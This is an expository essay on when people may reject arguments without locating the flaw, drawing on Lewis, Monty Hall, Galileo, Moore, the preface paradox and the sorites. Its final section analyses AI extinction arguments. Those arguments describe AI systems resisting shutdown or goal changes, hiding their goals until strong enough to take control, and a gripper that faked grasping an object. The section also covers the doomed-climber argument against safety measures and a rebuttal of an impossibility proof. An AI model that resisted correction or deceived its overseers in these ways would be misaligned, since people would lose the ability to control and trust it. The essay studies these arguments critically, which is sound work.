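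Lewis proposed as a test of honesty that nobody should put forward a philosophical theory that they cannot believe in their least philosophical moments. He took the incredulous stare to mean that modal realism fails this test, and he disagreed. He thought that the stare could not be answered but settled nothing. He admitted that he could not say how far a theory may depart from common sense before it should be rejected. He judged that the benefits of modal realism justified its departure, provided that no other theory offered the same benefits with a smaller one.

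Much of the book therefore attacks rival theories that treat possible worlds as only abstract representations. One such theory replaces each world with a set of sentences describing it. But a set of sentences describes a possible world only if they could all be true together, and that uses the notion of possibility that Lewis wanted to define. The philosopher Charles Pigden, who had corresponded with Lewis about the theory, commented years later that the aim of defining possibility came from Quine. Lewis assumed that a complete description of reality never needs words like "possible", and Pigden thinks that neither science nor common sense supports this assumption. Someone who doubts the assumption can leave possibility undefined and do without the extra worlds.

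Pigden was commenting on *David Lewis on his approach to philosophy, on his education* (Leiter, 2024), which quotes a 1991 lecture by Lewis. Lewis considered a philosopher who discovers a proof that he is the pope. Lewis said that if the philosopher cannot find what is wrong with the proof, "he should conclude that the proof has a flaw he cannot find". He gave the same advice about proofs that motion is unreal, that some truths are also false (Priest's view), and that there are no people or swizzle sticks.

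Several readers asked how a modal realist could say this. One answered that people who say "There are no talking donkeys" are speaking only of our world, just as someone who says "There is no milk" means there is none in the fridge, so Lewis can agree with them. Another replied that George Berkeley, who thought that tables consist of ideas, could also agree that there are tables. Perhaps a better answer is that Lewis wanted to protect the "positive convictions" of common sense. Unlike Unger, who denied the existence of things that people believe in, Lewis kept all of those things and added more. But the talking donkeys he added still conflict with common opinion, as he had admitted in 1986.

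### Whether disbelief is evidence

People who accept a paradoxical conclusion can point out that firm opinions are often wrong. The philosopher Thomas Kelly mentions the theory of relativity, which overturned beliefs about space and time that nobody had thought to question. Rinard argues from such cases in *Why Philosophy Can Overturn Common Sense*. A scientific argument always relies on some philosophical assumptions, such as that simpler theories are more likely to be true. If the argument defeats a common opinion, those assumptions must deserve more confidence than that opinion. A purely philosophical argument could rely on equally good premises, so it could succeed as well. An argument like Lewis's might therefore defeat common sense if its premises are good enough.

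The incredulous stare also seems not to depend on whether Lewis's worlds exist. Nothing in another world can affect ours, so people would stare just as hard if the worlds did exist. But his theory would also be just as useful if they did not, so this objection to the stare counts equally against his own argument from the theory's usefulness.

However, disbelief can draw on knowledge that a person can't put into words. An experienced bookkeeper may see that a total is far too high before she finds the wrong entry. She has reason to trust her reaction because she has often gone on to find the mistake, but nobody has a similar record of confirming judgements about other universes.

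A better reason for trusting the stare is that philosophers have argued for many startling conclusions, some of which contradict each other. Unger's argument implies that there are no donkeys, and Lewis's implies that there are infinitely many. A reader who accepted every argument she could not fault might end up believing both. Lawson, in *Common Sense in Metaphysics*, says people are also tempted to stare at the theories that there are no tables and that every fundamental particle has a mind.

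Lewis's question about how implausible is too implausible can be put in terms of probability. A reader might start with odds of a million to one against the existence of his worlds and take the theory's usefulness to multiply the odds in its favour by a hundred. She should then still think the odds are ten thousand to one against. If she had started at only ten to one against, she would end at ten to one in favour. Two people can therefore agree completely about the theory's usefulness and still disagree about whether to believe it, and neither Lewis nor his incredulous critics had a way to determine the right starting odds.

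In the 2020 survey, 49 philosophers (4.6% of those who answered) favoured Lewis's view that possible worlds are concrete. Another 54.8% thought that they are abstract, and 30% thought that there are none.

### The Monty Hall problem

Experts have also been incredulous about claims that are true. In the Monty Hall problem, suppose you pick door 1. The host knows where the prize is and always opens a different door that does not hide the prize.

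| Prize is behind | Chance | Host opens | If you stay | If you switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Door 1 | 1/3 | Door 2 or 3 | You win | You lose |
| Door 2 | 1/3 | Door 3 | You lose | You win |
| Door 3 | 1/3 | Door 2 | You lose | You win |

Switching wins in the last two cases, so it wins with a chance of 2/3.

People who think the chance is 1/2 because two closed doors remain mistakenly treat a host who avoids the prize like one who misses it by luck. The chance would be 1/2 if the host chose between doors 2 and 3 at random and happened to find no prize. If the prize were behind one of those doors, he would reveal it half the time. The chance that the prize is behind door 2 and he does not reveal it would therefore be 1/6, and the same goes for door 3. Together these make 1/3, equal to the chance that the prize is behind door 1.

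Marilyn vos Savant estimated that she received 10,000 letters about her column, nearly a thousand of them from people with doctorates. By her count, 92% of the letters from the general public and 65% of those from universities disagreed with her. Robert Sachs, a mathematician at George Mason University, asked her to confess her error for the sake of the public's mathematical skills. Vos Savant asked school classes to play the game themselves and count the results. The classes found that switching won far more often, and Sachs later apologised to her.

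A hundred games are usually enough. A player who always switches will win about 67 of them. If switching made no difference, she would win that many in fewer than one in a thousand sets of a hundred games.

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős also refused to believe the answer. His friend Andrew Vázsonyi recalled that Erdős gave in after watching a computer simulate the game many times, but complained that he still did not understand why. A few days later, the mathematician Ron Graham gave him an explanation he liked. For those few days, Erdős rejected his original conclusion without knowing what was wrong with his argument for it.

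### Galileo's squares

In *Two New Sciences* (1638), Galileo pairs each whole number with its square (1 with 1, 2 with 4, 3 with 9, and so on). Every number has exactly one square, and every square comes from exactly one number, so there seem to be as many squares as numbers. But only some numbers are squares, and squares become rarer as the numbers get larger. They make up a tenth of the numbers up to 100, a hundredth up to 10,000, and a thousandth up to a million.

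Galileo's spokesman accepts the pairing but refuses to conclude that there are equally many. He says that "equal", "greater" and "less" do not apply to infinite quantities. Leibniz was certain that a whole is greater than any of its parts, and drew the stronger conclusion that there is no such thing as the number of all numbers.

In the 1870s Cantor defined two collections as having the same size if their members can be paired one to one. By that definition there are as many squares as whole numbers. No contradiction follows, because the rule that a whole is greater than its part holds only for finite collections. Richard Dedekind even defined an infinite collection as one for which this rule fails.

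Leibniz was wrong to think that the pairing leads to a contradiction, but he was right that there are more numbers than squares in the sense that the numbers include all the squares and others besides. Cantor's definition did not refute this, and mathematicians still measure how rare the squares are. Cantor separated two ideas that Galileo and Leibniz had both expressed with "more".

### How these disputes ended

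The quarrel about Monty Hall ended because both sides accepted the same test. Each side predicted how often switching would win, and a class of schoolchildren could count the wins without relying on either side's reasoning. The calculation published in 1990 was short and correct, but many readers did not trust it until they had seen the count.

No experiment could settle how many squares there are. Mathematicians ended that dispute by showing which principle could be given up, finding that giving it up did no harm, and building a theory that they could hardly do without.

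Nobody can test Lewis's theory by looking at another world. He hoped it would succeed as set theory had, by being consistent and useful, and critics have not found a contradiction that he could not answer. But most philosophers who use possible worlds don't believe in his, and think they can have the same benefits without doing so.

The heap is harder to test than either. Counting grains cannot show where the boundary is, because people who agree on the exact number can still disagree about whether the grains make a heap. Counting also cannot refute Unger, since he would accept the count.

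## What could justify rejection without a located flaw (1965 to 2026)

No count or measurement would refute Unger's claim that there are no stones, yet most people are confident that he is wrong. There are four main ways to defend this sort of confidence. A person can argue that the denial of the conclusion is more certain than the premises taken together, that there is separate evidence for the denial, that similar arguments have usually turned out to be bad, or that such a long argument probably contains a mistake. Not all of these can justify strong disbelief, and the last is of little use against a short argument.

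### Comparing the conclusion with the premises

In a 1939 lecture, the British philosopher G. E. Moore held up his hands as proof that things exist outside our minds. He was surer of such facts than of any philosophical premise that implied the opposite. Frances, in *The Epistemic Consequences of Paradox*, calls this general strategy the Moorean move. Someone with a common-sense belief meets a philosophical argument against it. She judges that her belief is better supported than at least one of the premises, so she keeps it with little or no loss of confidence, although she has found no flaw in the argument.

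She may even be right to keep her belief when each premise, taken singly, looks better supported than it does. Suppose a valid argument has three premises that each seem 95% likely, while the denial of its conclusion seems 90% likely. If these judgements are independent, the chance that all three premises are true is only about 86%. The premises and the denial cannot all be true, so she has to exclude that combination and rescale the probabilities of the rest, as Voevodsky could have done with his two proofs. Her confidence in each premise then falls to about 78%, and her confidence in the denial to about 56%, so she still narrowly rejects the conclusion. If she had started 99.9% sure of the denial, she would have ended 99.3% sure of it and about 65% sure of each premise.

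Rejecting the conclusion requires this loss of confidence in the premises, which is much easier to see in a short argument. Suppose someone gives the conclusion of a valid argument a credence of 0.001. With three premises, her average doubt about them must be at least 0.333, but with ten thousand, an average of about 0.0001 is enough. If a critic asks her about three premises one at a time and she says she is 90% sure of each, her answers are inconsistent with her credence in the conclusion. She must then lower her confidence in at least one premise or raise her credence in the conclusion. With ten thousand premises, as in the paradox of the heap, each answer can seem reasonable on its own.

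Some philosophers think that Moore's comparison always favours common sense over philosophy. Lycan wrote in 2001 that science can correct common sense, but that metaphysics and philosophical intuition "can only throw spitballs". Rinard, who quotes him, argues that philosophical premises can be just as strong as common sense, and uses special relativity as an example. Most people assume that if Joe's piano recital and Sarah's baseball game happened at the same time, that is simply a fact. According to special relativity, it may be true in one frame of reference and false in another, and no frame is the correct one. The neo-Lorentzian view keeps the common-sense belief by adding that one frame is correct. It predicts exactly the same observations as relativity, so no experiment can decide between them. Most physicists choose relativity because it is simpler, so they reject a common-sense belief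 about time on the basis of a philosophical principle.

Rinard is right that nobody should dismiss an argument merely because its premises are philosophical. But as she acknowledges, a defender of common sense can reply that people were never as sure about simultaneity as they are that they have hands. The three-premise example suggests a further reply, that even if each premise of a philosophical argument deserves more trust than the opinion the argument contradicts, the premises together may deserve less. Moore's comparison can therefore favor either the argument or the opinion, and people have to make it separately for each argument.

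Thomas Kelly proposed a refinement in 2005. According to Rinard, he held that when a judgement about a particular case conflicts with a general principle, one should keep the judgement and give up the principle. The rule fits Diogenes' onlookers, who trusted what they saw more than Zeno's general premises. Rinard rejects the rule, and Pickavance (2011) argues in *Skeptics Can Win (But Almost Never Will)* that Kelly's criticism of scepticism fails. The rule would also have been bad advice in the Monty Hall problem, where the mistaken judgement was about a particular game and general principles corrected it. Judgements about particular cases deserve this priority only if the person making them judges such cases well, and she needs evidence to know whether she does.

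### Evidence from outside the argument

The students who sat a surprise exam on Wednesday had evidence of this kind. An observation supports the denial of a conclusion to the extent that it would have been less likely if the conclusion were true. The exam paper would hardly have been on the students' desks if surprise exams were impossible, so they did not have to weigh it against the premises of their argument. An incredulous stare at Lewis's worlds does not give this kind of support, because people would stare whether or not the worlds existed.

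A sceptic can choose a conclusion that no observation could count against. She might ask you to rule out that you are a brain in a vat being fed false appearances of hands. Rinard finds it extremely compelling that the appearance of a hand cannot favour your having hands over your being such a brain, since you would have the same appearance either way. An Eleatic could have said the same about the sight of Diogenes walking.

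Someone who rejects the sceptic's conclusion should probably concede this point. What she sees does not help her, so she must rely on Moore's comparison or argue that the vat story was improbable to begin with. But very few conclusions are this hard to test. If 256/81 were the exact value of π, Nicole's polygons would have shown it, and if competitors ignored every threat from a chain store, Selten could have watched them do it.

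Evidence of this sort is also missing, for a more ordinary reason, when nobody can check the conclusion, as with Anselm's God or Unger's stones. Kelly's *Common Sense as Evidence* treats common sense as evidence against both scepticism and theories that revise what ordinary objects there are. This would give people evidence against Unger without any new observation. But common sense can be independent evidence only if common opinions on the subject tend to be right for reasons unconnected with the dispute. That is easier to believe of opinions about where the furniture is than of opinions about whether atoms arranged like a table make up a further thing, because nobody has ever been able to check the latter.

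### A record of bad arguments

A person who cannot check the conclusion may still know how often similar arguments have misled her. The American psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander described such a case in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, an essay he reposted in 2019. When he was young, he read Immanuel Velikovsky's *Ages in Chaos*, a rewriting of ancient history, and it seemed obviously correct. The rebuttals then seemed obviously correct too, as did the replies to them, and so on for several more rounds.

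Alexander changed his approach after reading Velikovsky's rivals. They variously explained the story of Noah's Flood as a memory of the fall of Atlantis, a change in the Earth's orbit, a lost Ice Age civilisation, or giant waves from a meteor strike. All four explanations seemed practically proven to him, but at least three had to be false. He realised that he could not tell good arguments from bad ones in this field, so he decided to believe the professors of archaeology and ignore further arguments for unorthodox theories, however convincing they sounded.

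Alexander reasons that if false arguments sound as convincing as true ones, then how convincing an argument sounds is no evidence of whether it is true, and he should keep the opinion he already had. In most fields, true arguments are at least somewhat more convincing than false ones. As an invented example, suppose people can find an argument with no known flaw for half of all true extreme claims and a tenth of all false ones. The table shows the results for 100,000 extreme claims, depending on how many of them are true.

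| | If 1 in 1,000 is true | If 1 in 5 is true |
|---|---|---|
| True claims | 100 | 20,000 |
| True claims with an unfaulted argument | 50 | 10,000 |
| False claims with an unfaulted argument | 9,990 | 8,000 |
| Chance that a claim with an unfaulted argument is true | about 0.005 | about 0.56 |

The argument is equally strong evidence in both columns, since it multiplies the odds that the claim is true by five. The two readers reach different conclusions only because their priors (their credences before hearing the argument) differ, as in the dispute over Lewis's worlds. A reader with a prior of 0.001 still thinks the claim almost certainly false, while a reader with a prior of 0.2 should now think it slightly more likely true than false.

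If the prior also comes from a record, somebody has to decide which earlier claims to count. In Cicero's time, a person who heard that people live on the opposite side of the earth could have grouped that claim with travellers' tales, which were mostly false, or with geometers' conclusions, many of which were true.

A record also supports extreme confidence only if it is very long. Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule assumes that every success rate was equally likely at the outset, and it gives the next attempt a 1/(n + 2) chance of success after n failures in a row. The three hundred memoirs sent to the Paris Academy therefore justify a credence of about 0.003 that the next one would succeed, and about a thousand would be needed to justify 0.001. The academicians could be more confident because they also had mathematical reasons.

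Alexander acknowledges that people who protect themselves from arguments by refusing to believe anything that sounds weird will keep whatever they happened to believe first. To someone brought up among astrologers, for example, "Astrology doesn't work" sounds weird. Alexander also thinks that only people who never learn to distrust arguments can discover that something basic is wrong, though they are more likely to become terrorists or followers of Velikovsky.

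He answers by limiting the policy to notoriously deceptive arguments in fields he knows little about, and trusts his own reasoning elsewhere. He also praises doctors who ignore an exciting new study until others have repeated the work and reviewed the combined results, which they can safely do because somebody else is checking.

The philosopher Jeremy Fantl makes the related claim that a lack of expertise can help a person know that an argument is misleading. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a beginner would miss a flaw 95% of the time and a specialist 20% of the time. If the argument is flawless, neither will find a flaw. Finding none therefore multiplies the odds that it is flawless by only about 1.05 for the beginner, but by 5 for the specialist. The beginner can give little weight to his own failure to find a flaw, but not to the failure of every specialist who has looked. If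 he can construct a parody of the argument, he has better evidence against it than any record of past arguments.

Alexander observes that even his cleverest friends leave some arguments unanswered and carry on as before. One is Nick Bostrom's argument that we may well be living in a computer simulation. Another is the doomsday argument, which infers from the number of people born so far that humanity will probably die out fairly soon. But carrying on does not show that they reject the conclusions. Someone could give the simulation hypothesis a credence of 0.5 and still go to work, because it is unclear what she should do differently.

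### The author who expects mistakes

The mathematician Raymond Wilder thanked his colleagues in the preface to a 1952 textbook and added that the errors in it were not their fault. Makinson (1965), in *The Paradox of the Preface*, noticed something strange about such remarks. An author believes each statement in her book, or she would not have made it. But readers have found mistakes in her earlier books, so she also reasonably believes that at least one statement in this one is false. Her beliefs cannot all be true, and she knows it. (Wilder was right about his book. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the 1982 reprint has three pages of corrections.)

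Suppose the book contains 300 statements and she is 99% sure of each. If the chances of error are independent, she should be about 95% sure that at least one statement is false. She can then construct an argument against any of them, such as the first: the other 299 are true, at least one of the 300 is false, so the first is false. This argument is valid and she believes all its premises, but she rejects its conclusion because she is 99% sure of the first statement. She has no idea which premise is wrong. The encyclopedia describes a similar argument that anyone who admits to having some false beliefs can construct against any of their other beliefs. Rejecting a conclusion without finding the flaw is therefore much more ordinary than one would think from the famous paradoxes.

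Makinson tentatively concluded that each of the author's beliefs is rational but the whole set is not. He admitted that this might be unwelcome, since she would have to change her beliefs to make the set rational. Henry Kyburg had been more tolerant in 1961, holding that rational people may have beliefs that cannot all be true, provided they do not join them into a single contradictory belief. In a lottery with 100 tickets and one winner, for example, you can reasonably believe of each ticket that it will lose, and also believe that one will win.

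The encyclopedia objects that a paradox is also a set of beliefs that cannot all be true, so if such sets are harmless, it is hard to see why anyone should bother to solve paradoxes. It suggests that Kyburg might reply that people can tolerate an inconsistency spread over many beliefs but not one concentrated in a few. Arithmetic supports that reply. In the lottery, the doubts add up to 1 but average only about 0.01 per belief, which is hardly noticeable. In a set of three beliefs, they average a third, and someone who doubts a claim that much barely believes it.

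If each step in an argument relies on the one before, a single mistake anywhere removes the support for the conclusion, whereas a false statement on page 10 of a textbook may not affect page 200. If a reader thinks each step in a 300-step argument of this kind has a 99% chance of being right, she can therefore expect the argument to contain an error even before she reads it.

But expecting an error gives her a reason not to rely on the argument, not a reason to disbelieve its conclusion. If she thinks there is a 5% chance that all 300 steps are right, she must give the conclusion a credence of at least 0.05, which is fifty times 0.001. To go lower, she would have to count the conclusion's implausibility against the steps, which is Moore's comparison. The chance of an error also depends on how carefully people have checked. If checking makes each step 99.99% reliable, the chance that all 300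 are right rises to about 97%. A three-step argument has the same chance if each step is only 99% reliable, so a general expectation of mistakes does little to justify rejecting short arguments such as Zeno's or Curry's.

In another of the encyclopedia's examples, a student picks out a hundred logical truths from a list that also contains contradictions. She believes each of her answers but modestly expects at least one to be wrong. Standard probability theory can't represent her doubt, because it gives every logical truth a probability of 1. The inequality about premises has the same problem when a person doubts a principle of logic, as she may with the liar paradox. She can still treat that principle as one more uncertain premise, but then the theory is being applied to a person who is less than perfectly logical.

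### Whether common sense must be wrong somewhere

The Moorean move protects a common-sense belief by casting doubt on the premises against it. Frances draws a different moral from paradoxes in which the premises are common sense too. One of his examples is a sorites about money:

- Anyone worth less than $1 is poor.
- If everyone worth less than $1 is poor, so is everyone worth less than $2. If everyone worth less than $2 is poor, so is everyone worth less than $3. And so on.
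- Not everyone worth less than a trillion dollars is poor.

These claims seem to contradict each other, and he lists five possibilities:

1. The first claim is false, so someone with less than a dollar to her name is not poor.
2. The last claim is false, so even a person with 999 billion dollars is poor.
3. At least one of the steps in between is false, so a single dollar can make the difference.
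4. All the claims are true, and the simple reasoning that seems to lead from them to a contradiction is faulty.
5. All the claims are true and the reasoning is good, so a contradiction is true.

One of these must hold, and Frances argues that each is deeply counterintuitive, although he has to adjust the list for some complications about language. If he is right, common sense is wrong somewhere, and we can know this without solving the paradox. He applies the same method to the liar and to the problem of the many, a puzzle about objects whose exact parts are unclear. He concludes that a wise philosopher who understands these results should suspend judgement about an enormous number of claims, including very ordinary ones. He suspects, but does not believe, that his proofs are successful.

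It is hard to deny that common sense is wrong somewhere, and people who reject the conclusion of the sorites can accept this. It is less clear that they should suspend judgement. One of the hundred lottery tickets must win, but people don't suspend judgement about whether ticket 17 will lose. Similarly, a reader can be almost certain of the third possibility and still be sure that billionaires are not poor.

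Frances thinks she should no longer trust her judgement about such things, since it has proved badly wrong about language, logic, truth or ordinary facts. That is a good reason to be modest about particular solutions, but a much weaker reason to doubt that billionaires are rich. Frances himself thinks the published considerations currently favour Williamson's hidden boundary, but he does not consider them good enough to point anyone in the right direction. As with the grains of wheat, a reader who accepts the third possibility can spread her doubt over the steps, here at an average of about one in a trillion each, and has to give up only the general belief that one dollar never makes a difference.

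### Whether anyone could dismiss anything

If people may reject arguments in which they can find no flaw, a stubborn person could apparently use the same excuse against any argument. Hegel complained that someone who appeals to common sense has nothing more to say to anyone who does not feel the same, and so "tramples underfoot the roots of humanity". Rinard quotes him with some sympathy.

In 1973, Gilbert Harman discussed a puzzle that strengthens the worry. If you know that a claim is false, you know that any argument for it is misleading, and you should disregard what you know to be misleading. So it seems that once you know something, you may disregard every argument against it. Harman answered that new evidence can take away your knowledge, so after hearing the argument you may no longer know that the claim is false.

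Fantl, however, accepts what he calls the "unpalatable dogmatist conclusion" for some cases. According to the review of *The Limitations of the Open Mind* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, his main premise is that people in many ordinary situations can know an argument is misleading even after they have spent time on it, found every step compelling and failed to find the flaw. He adds that in such cases they should not be willing to lower their confidence.

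Harman and Fantl may both be right about different cases. You can reasonably keep trusting your memory of cooking a steak despite Buridan's argument, but Voevodsky should not have kept trusting his own proof after Simpson's argument. Fantl's rule does not help people who only think they know. Hume and the Port-Royal *Logic* could each have used it to disregard the other's proof about dividing a line, and at least one of them would have been wrong. Reid's traveller has the same difficulty if he cannot tell a coal pit from a puddle.

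The stubborn person still faces some limits. If she relies on evidence for the denial, she must have been less likely to have that evidence if the conclusion were true. If she relies on a record, she has to count the failures as well as the successes, and leave somebody free to examine new arguments. If she relies on the length of the argument, she has to say how often such steps go wrong. And if she doubts a premise, she must doubt it wherever it is used. Someone who rejects Lewis's worlds by denying that a theory's usefulness is any evidence of its truth cannot still cite usefulness as evidence for sets.

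These limits apply to Alexander's believer in astrology. Suppose she hears that astrologers do no better than chance at matching birth charts to people, and that they would do better if astrology worked. If she gives a credence of 0.01 to the conclusion that astrology doesn't work, her doubts about these two premises must add up to at least 0.99. If she distrusts the tests, she can mix up the charts of twenty friends, ask an astrologer she trusts to match them to the friends, and count how many he gets right.

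## Arguments about AI that remain unrebutted, and one that was answered (2014 to 2026)

Nobody has yet built a machine that outperforms humans at everything, so predictions about what one would do rest largely on arguments. Some of these arguments have startling conclusions, such as that advanced AI will probably kill everyone, or that work on making AI safe may increase the harm it does. Critics have raised many objections to the extinction argument, but none is generally accepted as decisive. By contrast, a claimed proof that machine learning cannot feasibly produce human-level AI received a precise answer within months.

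### The extinction argument from Bostrom to Grace

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the extinction argument famous in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstruct the reasoning from Bostrom and later authors roughly like this:

1. People cannot specify exactly what they want an AI system to do. King Midas wished that everything he touched would turn to gold, and then found that he could not eat.
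2. Almost any goal gives a system reason to keep itself running, keep its goal unchanged and acquire resources, because these things help it achieve the goal.
3. A system that can improve its own intelligence may quickly become far more intelligent than humans.
4. When people see that it is not doing what they meant, they will try to switch it off or change its goal. By line 2, it will resist.
5. By line 3, it will win.
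6. Therefore, humans will lose control of it, and perhaps their lives.

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, found Bostrom's book convincing when he first read it. By the time of his interview in *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris 2020), he had several objections. One was to the inference that AI systems will probably have dangerous goals because most possible goals are dangerous. He compared this to inferring that a plane with ten windows will probably fly with at least one open, because only one of the 1,024 combinations of open and shut windows has them all shut. Engineers reliably choose that combination. The likelihood of dangerous goals therefore depends on whether the process that produces AI systems favours safe goals in the same way.

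Garfinkel also doubted that progress would be as sudden as line 3 implies. If AI improves gradually, people should see small failures before catastrophic ones. Bostrom's defenders answer that a system with bad goals would hide them until it was strong enough to win. Garfinkel replied that some systems would try this too early and get caught, citing a robotic gripper that had learned to look as if it was holding an object when it was not. If each deception succeeds 90% of the time, the chance that fifty independent deceptions all succeed is about 0.5%. But catching a deceptive system helps only if its developers find out how to prevent the deception, or stop building stronger systems until they do.

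Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, outlined a version that does not need a sudden jump:

1. Any given superhuman AI system is likely to be goal-directed.
2. If people build goal-directed superhuman systems, the outcomes those systems aim at will probably be about as bad for humans as an empty universe.
3. If most such systems have bad goals, the future will very likely be bad, because they will take control of it, either rapidly or by gradually gathering power and resources.

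Suppose a reader gives each line a probability of 80%, assuming the lines before it are true. She must then think a disaster is at least 51% likely if people build superhuman AI. To lower that probability to 0.1%, she must give at least one line a probability of 10% or less.

Grace listed gaps that might give a reader such doubts. "Goal-directed" may change meaning between lines 1 and 2, as "raw" did in Buridan's argument about the steak. Businesses have reason to want systems that reliably get things done, but line 2 applies only to systems that seize every opportunity to advance their goal, because only these have a reason to take control of everything. A machine could tidy a house by following a huge number of rules such as "if in the hallway, move north", without looking for new ways to tidy. Grace also imagined that most customers would keep wanting systems like the text and image generators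 of 2022, which only turn an input into an output. That now looks less likely, since AI companies sell systems that carry out long tasks on their own, but these systems may still be far from trying to control everything.

Another gap concerns how close an AI system's values must be to ours. Yudkowsky, an early writer on these risks, had argued that leaving out a single human value, such as our dislike of boredom, could ruin the future. Grace answered that leaving out the nose would also ruin a picture of a face, but that programs trained on photographs hardly ever leave it out. She acknowledged that people might be able to fill any of the gaps she had found.

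### Yudkowsky and Soares

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares gave the argument its best-known current form in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In outline:

1. Developers do not write an AI system's goals. They adjust billions of numbers until the system performs well, and they cannot reliably read its goals from the numbers.
2. Training a system to succeed at hard tasks makes it pursue goals, but probably not the intended ones. Evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, yet humans use contraception.
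3. A superhuman system with almost any unintended goal would gain by taking resources that people need to live, and people could not stop it.
4. Developers can practise only on systems too weak to kill everyone. Their methods must then work the first time on one that can.
5. Therefore, if anyone builds superhuman AI with methods like today's, everyone will die.

This version no longer includes Midas's difficulty in saying what he wants. That weakens Grace's point about faces, because a system could learn exactly what people want and still pursue something else.

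Critics have concentrated on the comparison with evolution. Garfinkel had already pointed out in 2020 that our ancestors could not have aimed at passing on their genes, because they had no concept of a gene. An AI system that can understand the intended goal might adopt it with enough training. The philosopher William MacAskill objected in 2025 that developers can also do things that evolution could not, such as watch a system in many carefully chosen situations and look inside it. Yudkowsky and Soares can reply with line 4, since all this evidence comes from systems that could not yet take over. Neither side has shown how well lessons from weaker systems carry over to stronger ones.

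Adams (2026), in *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*, objects that such arguments rest on intuitions about intelligence, which has no technical definition. The objection is fair when a writer treats intelligence as a quantity that can grow without limit, but it is weaker against line 3, which requires only that the system be much better than people at tasks like planning, persuasion and designing weapons.

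Some popular objections do not address the argument's premises. Swoboda and colleagues examine the claim that talk of extinction distracts people from harms that AI already causes, such as misinformation. They find no evidence for some critics' claim that such talk has caused the growth in AI investment. Even if talk of extinction does distract people, extinction could still be likely.

They also report that few academic publications develop a rigorous case against the extinction argument. Garfinkel thought that Bostrom's readers had often kept their doubts to themselves because they assumed someone better informed had already answered them, perhaps in a private document. The lack of a decisive rebuttal is therefore weaker evidence for the argument than it would be if many specialists had tried hard to find one.

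### The doomed climber

In 2024, Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne argued in *AI Safety* that people who fear an AI catastrophe may have reason to avoid safety measures. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet up, she asks you for chalk. The chalk will help her climb higher but will not prevent the fall, so it is better to refuse and let her break a few bones now. They apply the same reasoning to AI:

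1. A safety failure will certainly occur. (They suggest counting any event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.)
2. If the first failure comes when AI is more powerful, you should expect a worse outcome overall.
3. You expect AI to be more powerful at its first failure if you provide safety measures than if you don't.
4. If you expect an action to make things worse, you shouldn't do it.
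5. Therefore, you should not provide safety measures.

Cappelen and colleagues present this as "apparently sound reasoning that leads to a highly implausible conclusion", and leave readers who find line 5 repugnant to decide which premise to reject.

A parody of the argument that forbids surgeons to sterilise their instruments fails, because sterilising a scalpel does not make it more powerful. Aircraft safety checklists are a closer match, since they may have encouraged airlines to use larger planes, which kill more people when they crash. Cappelen and colleagues answer that the benefits of air travel outweigh those deaths. Defenders of AI safety can claim the same about AI, but Cappelen and colleagues call that claim highly speculative, because a system that could cure cancer could also create a horrific virus.

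Line 1 is easier to doubt than the others, but a small doubt is not enough. Suppose the damage AI can do doubles every year and safety measures would postpone the first failure by three years. The failure would then be eight times as bad, so the measures reduce the expected damage only if they also bring the chance of a failure below one in eight. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that safety can become good enough, because it depends on fallible people and devices and requires precision, while great power can do damage even when used at random.

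In their most interesting counterexample, a terrorist plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, a town of 30,000 and a city of 400,000. You can save only the village. If you do, the first attack will kill 30,000 people instead of 2,000, but total deaths will fall from 432,000 to 430,000. Cappelen and colleagues class this as a challenge to line 3, though it fits line 2 better because it shows that a worse first disaster can be part of a better overall outcome.

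They reply that nobody can be sure an AI catastrophe is inevitable, since a superintelligent system might ignore humans as humans ignore ants. But that possibility also makes line 1 less certain. Their better reply is that AI that seems safe will attract more funding, which could make the final catastrophe happen sooner. If so, whether safety measures do harm depends on how investors and regulators react to accidents, which the story of the climber cannot settle.

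### A proof that human-level AI is out of reach

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), van Rooij, Guest and colleagues claimed to "formally prove" that creating human-level AI is intractable, meaning that the computing time required grows too fast for any realistic computer. They concluded that nobody needs to expect human-level AI soon and that AI systems built in the near future are "at best decoys".

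Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, explains how the proof works. An engineer has a way of collecting examples of situations and of how people behaved in them. The engineer's task is to find a reasonably short program that picks a suitable behaviour slightly more often than random guessing would. If 3 out of 100 possible behaviours are suitable, for example, guessing succeeds 3% of the time, and the program must do a little better. The argument then runs roughly as follows:

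1. Suppose someone has a supply of strings of 0s and 1s, each with a label. She knows that either some short, fast program labels them all correctly, or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin. No feasible method can always tell which.
2. If a feasible method could perform the engineer's task, she could run it on the strings and check whether the resulting program beats the coin. She would then know which.
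3. So no feasible method can perform the engineer's task.
4. Anyone who builds human-level AI by learning from examples has performed the engineer's task.
5. Therefore, nobody can feasibly build human-level AI in this way.

Line 1 depends on assumptions that most computer scientists believe but nobody has proved. Guerzhoy, however, found the flaw in a change between lines 2 and 4. In line 2, the method must work on any examples that a computer can efficiently generate, including ones unrelated to people, but in line 4 it only has to work on human behaviour, which is highly structured. Human chess moves, for instance, follow the rules of chess, so a learner can ignore most of the patterns that would otherwise be possible. Van Rooij and colleagues used the letter D for both sources of examples, which makes the change easy to miss.

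Guerzhoy also parodied the argument by replacing "human-level AI" throughout with "recognising the images in ImageNet", a large collection of labelled photographs. The mathematics stays the same, so it would follow that no computer can feasibly learn to classify those photographs, but computers have done so since 2012. Unlike Gaunilo, whose island parody showed only that Anselm's proof had a fault somewhere, Guerzhoy also identified the fault.

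The proof establishes that no feasible method can learn everything, but it leaves the particular case open. The Paris Academy's first reason for refusing to read solutions to the squaring of the circle had the same limitation.

Guerzhoy considers one possible defence of the proof, that it allows only examples a computer can efficiently generate. He finds this defence suggested both in the paper and by van Rooij. He answers that such examples still include strings that no human would be likely to produce. To repair the proof, someone would have to describe human behaviour mathematically and show that it is hard to learn, taking into account methods that suit a particular kind of data, as some neural networks suit photographs.

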